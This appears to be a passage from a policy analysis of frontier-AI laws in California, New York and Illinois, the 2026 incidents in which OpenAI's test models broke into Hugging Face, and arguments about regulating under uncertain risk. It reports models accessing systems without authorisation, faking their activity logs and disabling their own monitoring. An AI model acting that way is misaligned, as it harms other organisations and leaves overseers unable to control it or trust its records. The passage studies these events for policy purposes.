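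From January 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, which California does not require. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials it reasonably needs, including documents that the public sees only in redacted form. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

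Such an audit could have settled whether OpenAI had assessed the risks for which it published no tiers.

However, the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is strict enough. The law firm Akerman compares the law to federal securities rules, which require companies to disclose information and leave investors to judge it. By the same logic, Illinois can learn that a company accepts a high risk, but the state cannot object.

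Illinois may also struggle to find auditors. The law requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". California's SB 813 could help create that profession, but the state agency responsible has until January 2028, when audits begin in Illinois, to set up its system.

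### The right starting point?

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, finds that all three states built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws differ mainly in how quickly and thoroughly officials can check on developers.

| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
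| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | No | No | No |

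The American Enterprise Institute calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good argument against writing particular tests or safeguards into law, but it is less persuasive against New York's original ban, because a court could apply the words "unreasonable risk" to any future model without the legislature updating them.

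The laws' sponsors praised them more highly but also treated them as a beginning. Gounardes called New York's law "the strongest law in the country", and Pritzker called Illinois's "most-protective-in-the-nation", as MeriTalk reported. Bores said New York had proved that SB 53 was "merely a first step". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) states the worry behind such remarks more bluntly: "mere transparency is insufficient".

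In September 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the laws' sponsors in all three states urged AI companies to negotiate a safety pact and let outsiders verify it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said the technology was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* that by November Newsom was proposing baseline safety standards for developers.

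### What copying shows

CSIS sees signs of an "emerging consensus" among legislators on regulating frontier models through safety frameworks. Legislators increasingly agree on this policy, but their three similar laws don't amount to separate findings about the risk. New York's legislators even repeated California's statement that "there is concern" about catastrophic risks.

Suppose a disclosure law is as likely to be a good idea as a bad one, and a legislature that studies the question for itself reaches the right answer 70% of the time. If three legislatures study it separately and all approve the law, the probability that it is a good idea is:

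0.7³ ÷ (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93%

If the second and third copy the first, the probability stays at 70%. The real case lies in between, because New York had studied the subject before California passed SB 53. But New York's legislature had concluded something different, that some models should not be released, and it gave this up in a negotiation with the governor. Illinois's unanimous House vote is also weak evidence about the danger, since Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill and legislators who doubt the danger can still vote for disclosure.

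Copying has practical advantages. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed New York's changes as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". Dougherty reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so developers have good reason to follow the same rules everywhere. Each state that adopts the rules also adds an attorney general who can enforce them.

New York and Illinois also copied a weakness in California's law. The June version of New York's bill would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm. New York's amended law and Illinois's law both use California's narrower rule, so a developer whose dangerous model is stolen doesn't have to report the theft itself to any of the three states unless someone is hurt.

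The states will also learn less about which rules work if they all adopt the same ones. Illinois's audits are the most useful exception, and California and New York can benefit from them without passing new laws. If an auditor reports that a company has broken its framework, the attorneys general of both states can read the published report and investigate.

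## California after the AI security incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar incidents. Nobody reported any injuries, but researchers had warned for years that AI systems might act against their developers' wishes, and some politicians had called such dangers hypothetical.

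SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months, and the event was the first real test of its reporting duty, which New York and Illinois had copied.

### Why the state did not require a report

Two committees of the California Assembly held a hearing on 10 August. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told them that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

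Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, so they clearly don't apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compare each part of that definition with the facts.

The first condition is deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena considered it debatable whether this condition was met, because the models might have been using every available means to complete their task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. The case for deception became stronger in late August, when the research organisation METR reported that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

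The deception must also have happened outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company, so Arnold and Llerena think the event arguably qualifies. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the exception more broadly, as covering the whole evaluation. Arnold and Llerena's interpretation fits the wording better.

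The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". This requires connecting a break-in that did limited damage with a future catastrophe. A worried expert will easily make that connection, because a model that breaks into one company might break into a power grid next. A sceptic can answer that OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards for the test, so the event is weak evidence about models in ordinary use.

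Although SB 53 mostly avoids the dispute about catastrophic risk, whether the state learns of a near miss depends on it. Arnold and Llerena object that officials need the details of an incident to judge what it demonstrates, but the law requires that judgment before anyone has to send them the details.

The California State Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described the reporting duty as covering incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out the fourth category, deception, which was the only one that might have applied, so some legislators may not have known it existed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

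Even a compulsory report might not have told the state much. Arnold and Llerena note that the existing laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary, which is less than OpenAI published voluntarily. The state may have missed more by not hearing about other incidents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

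### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

In July, Senator Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. By September, he was saying that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident "had it been signed into law". The final text of SB 1047 defined a reportable incident differently.

| | SB 53, deception category | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|
| What must have happened | A model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring | A model acted on its own and not at a user's request, or controls failed critically, among other possibilities |
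| Exception for tests | Yes, if the test was designed to elicit the deception | None |
| Link to a larger disaster | The incident demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | The incident demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm |
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days | 72 hours |

OpenAI's models did something nobody had requested, and the controls meant to contain them failed. Under SB 1047, nobody would have had to prove deception or argue about the purpose of the test. Wiener is therefore probably right, if the models were large and expensive enough for the bill to apply, as leading models in 2026 very likely were. But the bill also required a link to a much larger disaster. A developer that saw no such link could have kept quiet and defended that decision in court.

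Reporting an incident also does not prevent it. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess a model's risks before using it, but not if they were only training or evaluating it, as OpenAI was. Nathan Calvin of Encode makes a better case for the bill by pointing to its compulsory audits, which would have begun in 2026. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's test environment was insecure, but could easily have missed it by visiting only once a year.

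Earlier reports might have helped more. According to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. If it had told the state within 72 hours, officials would have had about two months' warning before the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI would first have had to decide that the activity demonstrably increased the risk of a disaster, when little had happened yet.

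Tara Gallegos, a spokesperson for Governor Newsom, answered the criticism by pointing out that Newsom had signed SB 53, which was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is only partly reassuring, because the yearly review begins in 2027 and only the legislature can change the definitions.

Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the eight members of Congress who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, said they did not regret doing so. Most of the others declined to comment or did not reply. Khanna blames the incident on reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding success, and wants a federal institute to regulate it. He can consistently believe that the danger is real and that California was the wrong government to deal with it. But two years after the veto, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, and the White House Accord that followed in September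 was voluntary.

Wiener went further, saying that people had dismissed his warnings as science fiction and that "it turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong". He was right that models might soon attack other people's systems without being told to. An event in which nobody died does not refute the critics who doubted that AI would cause mass casualties, though it gives them less reason to be confident.

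### What an incident does to a disagreement

The incidents gave both camps the same new evidence, but shared evidence doesn't necessarily bring people closer together. Suppose two experts disagree about whether developers are losing the ability to control their most capable models. The sceptic puts the probability at 2% and the worried expert at 50%. They agree that an incident like OpenAI's is five times as likely if the claim is true. Each should then multiply their odds by five:

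new odds = old odds × 5

| | Sceptic | Worried expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any incident | 2% | 50% | 48 points |
| After one | 9% | 83% | 74 points |
| After two | 34% | 96% | 62 points |
| After three | 72% | 99% | 27 points |

These invented numbers show how the first incident can widen the gap in percentage points even though both experts become more worried. Further incidents eventually close the gap if each is independent evidence. The real incidents were not fully independent. Several happened during tests of hacking ability, and the Assembly's background paper reports that Anthropic's three cases involved a misconfigured test environment. A sceptic can reasonably treat the incidents as repeated evidence of careless testing, which companies know how to fix.

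The real experts may not agree on the factor of five either. Arnold and Llerena list questions that would help settle it, some from the AI researcher Stephen Casper. They ask how secure the test environment was, whether OpenAI's instructions put the models under unusual pressure to succeed, and how hard it was to stop the models. If the environment was poorly secured and the pressure was strong, the event is weaker evidence of how models will behave elsewhere.

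Outside investigators could answer only some of these questions. METR and Redwood Research examined the incident with OpenAI's permission, but OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

The California Attorney General treats the incident as evidence about OpenAI's conduct. In his complaint, he dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In his view, the state can hold a company responsible without deciding whether AI might one day permanently escape human control. But he also says the models behave unpredictably and often deceptively, which is the behavior that worries people who expect a loss of control.

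OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This argument may help OpenAI in court, but it makes the incidents harder to dismiss as one company's mistake.

In February, the International AI Safety Report concluded that existing systems could not cause a loss of control. That conclusion still holds after the incidents, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it within days. The event fits the EU's broader definition of loss of control much better than the report's.

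### From OpenAI's request to Newsom's order

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would make AI companies disclose such attacks. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company wanted the law to cover models during training and testing, and to make developers monitor them for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

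This definition has a large advantage over the one in SB 53 because security engineers can investigate whether a model could have compromised someone's data without needing a view on catastrophe. But it is closely fitted to the incident that had just embarrassed OpenAI. It would not cover a model that disabled its own monitoring and never touched another company's systems. According to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to do that.

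Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, criticised companies that "complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails". Calvin welcomed the request itself, because many policymakers still did not realise that a model could be dangerous before its release.

With the legislative session nearly over, Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September. He cited AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI. As in his 2024 veto message, he did not mention expert disagreement or the probability of a catastrophe.

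Newsom asked state officials to assess four changes to the law by 16 November:

- placing independent auditors inside large developers' labs
- having auditors verify the safety documents that developers must file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- expanding the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the events of that summer

He also told the Government Operations Agency to publish its SB 813 criteria for auditors by May 2027, about eight months ahead of the law's deadline. That could also help Illinois's developers find auditors in time.

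Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that SB 1047 had included audits and a kill switch. Newsom had insisted on empirical evidence in 2024, and the incidents provided some, so he could change his mind without contradicting himself. Kuang attributes the change to growing public alarm and describes Newsom as a likely candidate for president in 2028. The two explanations can both be true, because the incidents that provided the evidence also alarmed voters.

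### Which proposals answer what happened?

The agency answered on 18 November with an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Four outside experts advised on it: Jason Goldman, a former White House and Twitter official; Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation; Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser; and Rob Reich, who studies technology governance. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency recommended moving from disclosure to binding rules set by the state. Some of its recommendations respond directly to events that had been observed, while others depend more on predictions.

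| Recommendation | What had already happened | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Wider incident reporting, within 48 hours | SB 53 did not require reports of the incidents | Which lesser incidents are worth reporting |
| Outside testing during training and before release | Unreleased models harmed another company | Whether tests would find rare or hidden behaviour |
| Minimum standards set by the state | Companies wrote their own standards and argued about what they meant | How much risk is acceptable |
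| Power to order an emergency shutdown | Models acted outside their developer's control | Whether a developer would refuse to act, and whether a shutdown would work |
| Power to cap AI that designs its successors | Companies were using AI to help develop AI | Whether this would lead to a catastrophe |

The recommendation to widen reporting has the strongest support. A sceptic who considers the Hugging Face attack a simple security failure can still want officials to know about it. Wider reporting would also fix a fault in the existing law, which left companies to judge how significant an incident was before anyone else had heard of it.

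Compulsory outside testing has good support too. SB 53 already covers the risks of models in internal use, but developers assess those risks themselves. After the July incident, outsiders could investigate only what OpenAI allowed. Even willing auditors may hold back. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing about "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. Auditors would have less reason to please a company that couldn't choose them. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the agency suggested licensing auditors and considering whether officials should assign them to companies.

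The shutdown power would probably not have prevented the July incident. The state could use it when a company refused to contain a dangerous system, but in July OpenAI did not know what its models were doing. The company says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Monitoring and incident reports would have been more relevant.

The power might still be useful in a future emergency, because a company could be slow to switch off a profitable model or might disagree with officials about the danger. A related recommendation would require developers of large AI systems to show in advance that they can shut their models down. This requirement is easier to defend on the available evidence because it tests a safeguard everyone would want to work.

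The proposed cap relies most heavily on disputed forecasts. It concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsom's office calls this "potentially dangerous" and warns that people could lose sight of how AI is developing. Some experts fear that each generation of models would build a more capable one faster than anyone could check it. Sceptics expect limits on computing power, data or the models' own judgment to slow the process.

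None of the summer's incidents settles that dispute, because breaking into a website does not show that a model can build a better model. Anyone who wants to use the cap before the first clear case will have to rely on a forecast. The agency also recommended that developers be required to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would at least give both sides better evidence about the trend.

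Giving officials the power to impose a cap is also milder than imposing one. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI praised the report for including a ban on recursive self-improvement, but Newsom's office describes only an authority to limit it. Sceptics might accept that authority because they believe no official would ever need it, but the disagreement would resume when somebody wanted to use it.

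### Objections and the next governor

Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) collects favourable reactions, mostly from safety advocates. It relies on press releases from the governor's office, which had no reason to publicise critics. Anthropic, which would have to follow the new rules, was also encouraged by the proposals on independent evaluation. The company's statement came from Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, its chief global affairs officer, who had earlier co-led the California Report on Frontier AI Policy.

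Smaller companies have more reason to object, because the state's minimum standards would apply to all AI developers. This would address Newsom's 2024 complaint that SB 1047 ignored small models that might be dangerous, but it would impose costs on the firms least able to afford them. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, had already warned that OpenAI's more modest proposals would burden "smaller upstarts" (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Setting stricter standards for more capable models would reduce this problem.

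Another objection is that California can't control the rest of the world. Wiener says that "the genie is out of the bottle", because anyone can download and modify many open-source models, including foreign ones. A shutdown order to a Californian company would not affect those copies. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued in August that such models were only months behind the leading models and that defenders would need "really superior models" to resist them. If he is right, a cap on AI development could weaken the defence as well as the threat. Lehane still wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development.

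Khanna's preference for federal rules is reasonable in principle, because a national regulator would have more expertise and could cover every American developer. But President Trump had called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy", so if California waited for Washington, it might end up with no binding standards at all.

Newsom's term was almost over when the recommendations came out, so their adoption depended largely on his successor, Xavier Becerra. In September, neither Becerra nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, had committed to firm AI safety policies, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). By November, Becerra had won and called the recommendations "a starting point that I will build on".

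On 1 December, Newsom said he would sign another executive order the following week so that state agencies could start preparing for laws the legislature had not yet passed (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). He said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. He didn't name them, but Senator Josh Becker had proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, had proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations.

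Newsom wanted a special session, which would let new laws take effect immediately. The new legislature was not due to be sworn in until 7 December, so Becerra was more likely than Newsom to call it. Becerra promised to move quickly on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". That list covers four of the five main recommendations. It omits the cap on self-improving AI, for which the incidents of 2026 provide the least evidence.

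## The decision rules compared, and whether they can be justified without an agreed probability

None of the ten cases relies on a numerical probability of catastrophe. Scientists, officials and legislators either decided by other means or left the decision to someone else.

| Case | Mentions expert disagreement? | Who judges the risk | Who bears the burden of proof | What triggers action | Error it risks |
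|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | The writers describe it; governments decide | Nobody | Nothing | Giving governments an excuse to wait |
| British and American risk assessments, 2023–24 | Yes, in the British government papers | Officials, a parliamentary committee and researchers | Nobody | Nothing | Preparing too little |
| White House policy, 2023–26 | No | Developers and, from June 2026, the NSA | Those who want limits | Training compute in 2023; hacking ability in 2026 | Acting too late |
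| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Indirectly, as incomplete scientific data | Developers, with the AI Office checking | Developers | Training compute, then risk tiers that developers define | Letting lenient developers accept too much risk |
| SB 1047 | No | Developers, then courts | The state, in court | Training compute and cost | Discouraging useful models, or penalising carelessness too late |
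| Newsom's veto | No | The governor | Those who want limits | A "trajectory analysis", with no danger level | Acting too late |
| California Report | Yes, about the pace of progress | Legislators, later | Not assigned | Four kinds of threshold compared, none chosen | Collecting information that nobody uses |
| SB 53 | Only that "there is concern" | Developers | The state | Training compute and revenue; for most incident reports, injury or death | Missing near misses |
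| New York and Illinois laws | In New York, only that "there is concern" | Developers; in Illinois, auditors check compliance | The state | Much the same as SB 53 | Missing near misses in three states at once |
| California's proposals, November 2026 | Not in the order that requested them | Auditors and state officials | Increasingly, developers | Releases, incidents, and AI that designs its successor | Stopping useful work after a false alarm |

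### Early triggers, mild duties

Seven of the ten documents require or recommend that developers test their models, disclose what they find or report incidents. Five also let developers make the first judgment about how dangerous their models are. This combination is popular because people can accept it without agreeing about the danger, but a state learns less from reporting when companies judge their own incidents.

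The stricter alternative, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, did not survive in either California or New York.

The triggers that apply early mostly require paperwork. Biden's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations was higher than any existing model had reached when he set it, according to Lawfare, so it would have covered the next generation of models in time. But it only required their developers to report to the government. The EU's threshold is the main exception, because a developer whose model crosses it must also reduce the risks.

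Triggers for stronger action tend to come late. Anthropic's draft bill required a catastrophe to be imminent, and the White House acted only after Anthropic had announced Mythos. Incident reports can also come too late or not at all, in Europe as well as in the American states. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds "key limitations" in the European reporting duty.

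Triggers are hard to set well. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. It also cites experiments in which groups had to pay jointly to avert a climate disaster. When players did not know where the danger began, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate. That result is a reason to publish thresholds, which the White House has refused to do.

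Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and governments would file plans for particular scenarios. People who disagree about how likely a scenario is can still say what they would do if it happened. The registry would make responses more predictable, but it would not make the warning arrive sooner.

### The case against using probabilities

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on experts' estimates of existential risk. If the estimates are that unreliable, governments were right to leave them out.

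One argument starts from the principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a government that restricts AI because of a 10% chance of extinction must be able to explain where the 10% came from.

Narayanan and Kapoor think there are only three ways to justify a probability of extinction by AI, and that all of them fail. A forecaster can count similar events in the past, as a car insurer does, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. They can also rely on a theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor say produces "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance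 of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it at almost zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' success on other questions gives a government little reason to trust their estimates of very rare dangers. In their thought experiment, one forecaster gives the true probability of every event. A second gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%, and so greatly exaggerates the rarest dangers. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to detect the second forecaster's error with a standard scoring rule.

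The number is this high partly because the forecasters answer different questions. If they all answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event less than 1% likely. But even 1,000 is a lot of questions about rare events, and skill at predicting floods or coups might not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about AI catastrophes may be more likely to take up forecasting. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

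They make a good case that no existing estimate deserves much authority, but this alone doesn't support their conclusion about restrictions, because an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set them aside because they think people who want to restrict freedom should have to justify their numbers. Their conclusion therefore depends on where they put the burden of proof, which isn't a statistical question.

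The essay also says that restrictions are likely to increase existential risk. One commenter asked how anyone could be confident of that if nobody can forecast the risk. The commenter agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

The principle about freedom might also protect people who never agreed to bear the risk, since they could reasonably reject a company's belief that its model is safe. Whether it does depends on whether exposing people to a danger counts as limiting their freedom.

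Casper and colleagues group Narayanan and Kapoor with Newsom, who demanded empirical evidence in his veto message. This is a little unfair, because Narayanan and Kapoor support many measures that don't depend on evidence of harm.

### Doing nothing is also a bet

*Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) argues that policymakers cannot avoid betting. Someone at a crosswalk who refuses to estimate the danger must still cross or wait. Likewise, a government that leaves AI alone is betting that restrictions would do more harm than good. In the earlier example of the three experts, a government that rejected the $5 billion regulation would be acting as if the probability of the accident were below 0.5%, whether or not any minister believed that.

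The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that choices imply probabilities but doubts that those probabilities are reliable. In *‘We simply do not know’*, he points out that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. He asks whether the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and suggests that nobody has a basis for an answer.

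Sunstein and Phillips-Robins can both be right, because a government may have no good estimate and still need a default, a policy that applies until someone shows it is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's default is to leave AI development unrestricted. They can defend it by appealing to liberty, but it still depends on the probability, since few people would keep that default if they thought the chance of extinction was 50%.

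### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor propose instead that governments build resilience, meaning society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. For example, a request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would rather improve email filters and browsers than restrict the model. They would control access to dangerous materials and equipment to guard against biological weapons.

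"AI as Normal Technology" describes many of its proposed measures as "no regret" policies, meaning they would help however AI develops. They include transparency rules, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early warning systems, so the list overlaps with much of SB 53 and the California Report. The paper opposes measures that confine powerful AI to a few companies, such as licences or bans on open-weight models. It argues that the knowledge needed to build such AI is already too widespread for these rules to work, and that if everyone depends on a few models, a single flaw or theft could endanger everyone.

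In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor say policies need the most justification when they act on anticipated harm, restrict people who aren't directly responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. By these criteria, they consider voluntary government testing before release fairly mild, and they accept that it could give defenders time to prepare. In their 2025 essay, they preferred liability to precaution, though they noted that causation is hard to establish and that the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful work.

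The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because Hugging Face's defences worked better than OpenAI's own controls. But they also argued that organisations would give AI systems access to consequential decisions only after the systems had proved reliable in less important work, and in this attack the models broke into systems that nobody had given them access to.

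Resilience does not always suit both camps. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour competition and open models, and they admit that these might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The AI Futures Project, a research group that expects very rapid progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will begin to improve itself within 2 to 10 years. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about what AI can't do will then no longer hold. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing openness cautiously and being ready to change course, but that works only if governments notice in time when a change is needed.

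### Keeping the option to stop

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay now for an "option" to prevent it later. The option lets a government wait for better information without losing the ability to act.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to collect information, hire experts, arrange audits and write rules that take effect only if a stated condition is met. They would spend almost unlimited public money on these measures. They argue that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being useless, a 5% chance of making the most important invention in history go better would justify the cost. Their argument assumes that AI has a real chance of transforming the world within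 ten years, so someone who firmly doubts that can reject it.

An option is also worth little if a government can't use it in time. Suppose $1 billion buys the staff and legal powers to shut down a dangerous AI system, which would prevent a $1 trillion loss. The purchase pays for itself if:

chance of the danger × chance of noticing it in time > $1 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.1%

The danger has to be only 0.2% likely if officials would notice in half of all cases, but 5% likely if they would notice in one case in 50. Testing and incident reports improve the odds of noticing, so irreversibility is an argument for them as well as for shutdown powers. It is a weaker argument for liability, since a court awards damages only after the harm.

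The same reasoning supports a cap on AI development only if waiting would destroy the option to stop. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). An early cap would make sense if self-improving AI could escape control before a government reacted. But that depends on a forecast of how fast AI will improve, and sceptics reject that forecast. A cap might also be hard to undo. Winter and Bullock warn that governments find it difficult and costly to change course once they have chosen a way to regulate.

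### When one mistake costs more than the other

A government can also argue for precaution by comparing the harm its possible mistakes could cause. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considers the weakest versions of the precautionary principle quite sensible. Under these versions, a lack of decisive evidence is not a reason to refuse to regulate. That answers critics who opposed SB 1047 because there was little evidence of mass casualties, but it doesn't show that the bill was the right response. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, using Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" to argue that the worst case could justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence.

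In a stricter version of the idea, called maximin, the government chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein discusses an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, it seems foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

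The example is persuasive because you give up so little. John Rawls, the philosopher who made maximin famous, thought the rule made most sense when people could not estimate the probabilities, cared little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and faced a possible outcome they could hardly accept.

Disclosure meets the condition about gains fairly well, because a company that publishes its test results can still release its model. A requirement to show that a shutdown would work does too, but a cap on AI development does not. Sunstein notes that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. He still thinks strong protective measures against an unknown chance of genuine catastrophe are reasonable if waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and accepts that some may prove unnecessary.

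Phillips-Robins objects that maximin can't be right as a general rule. Suppose a new heart drug will almost certainly save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001% chance that trials have missed a defect that would harm millions of people. A regulator following maximin would reject the drug. Gardiner would avoid such results by ignoring unrealistic threats, but Phillips-Robins replies that a regulator needs probabilities to decide which threats are realistic. For AI, deciding that means settling the original dispute, because the firmest sceptics think extinction is unrealistic.

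Gardiner applied maximin to genetically modified crops, and another philosopher, Jon Elster, applied it to nuclear power. Sunstein, who is sympathetic to the rule in some circumstances, says both examples now look badly out of date.

### Precaution has victims too

Nuclear power shows how excessive caution can do harm. Winter and Bullock blame regulation for making it uncompetitive, and estimate that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that more nuclear power would have prevented. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the victims.

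The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, makes a similar argument about AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day, and argues that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it now increases life expectancy if:

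(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97%

This result comes mostly from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33%. The calculation also compares launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom allows for a delay during which AI becomes safer, waiting is sometimes the better choice in his model, though usually for less than ten years.

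His figure for daily deaths can be used to test a shorter delay. If superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, a one-year delay would cost about 62 million lives. With about 8 billion people at risk, the delay would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than:

62 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.8 percentage points

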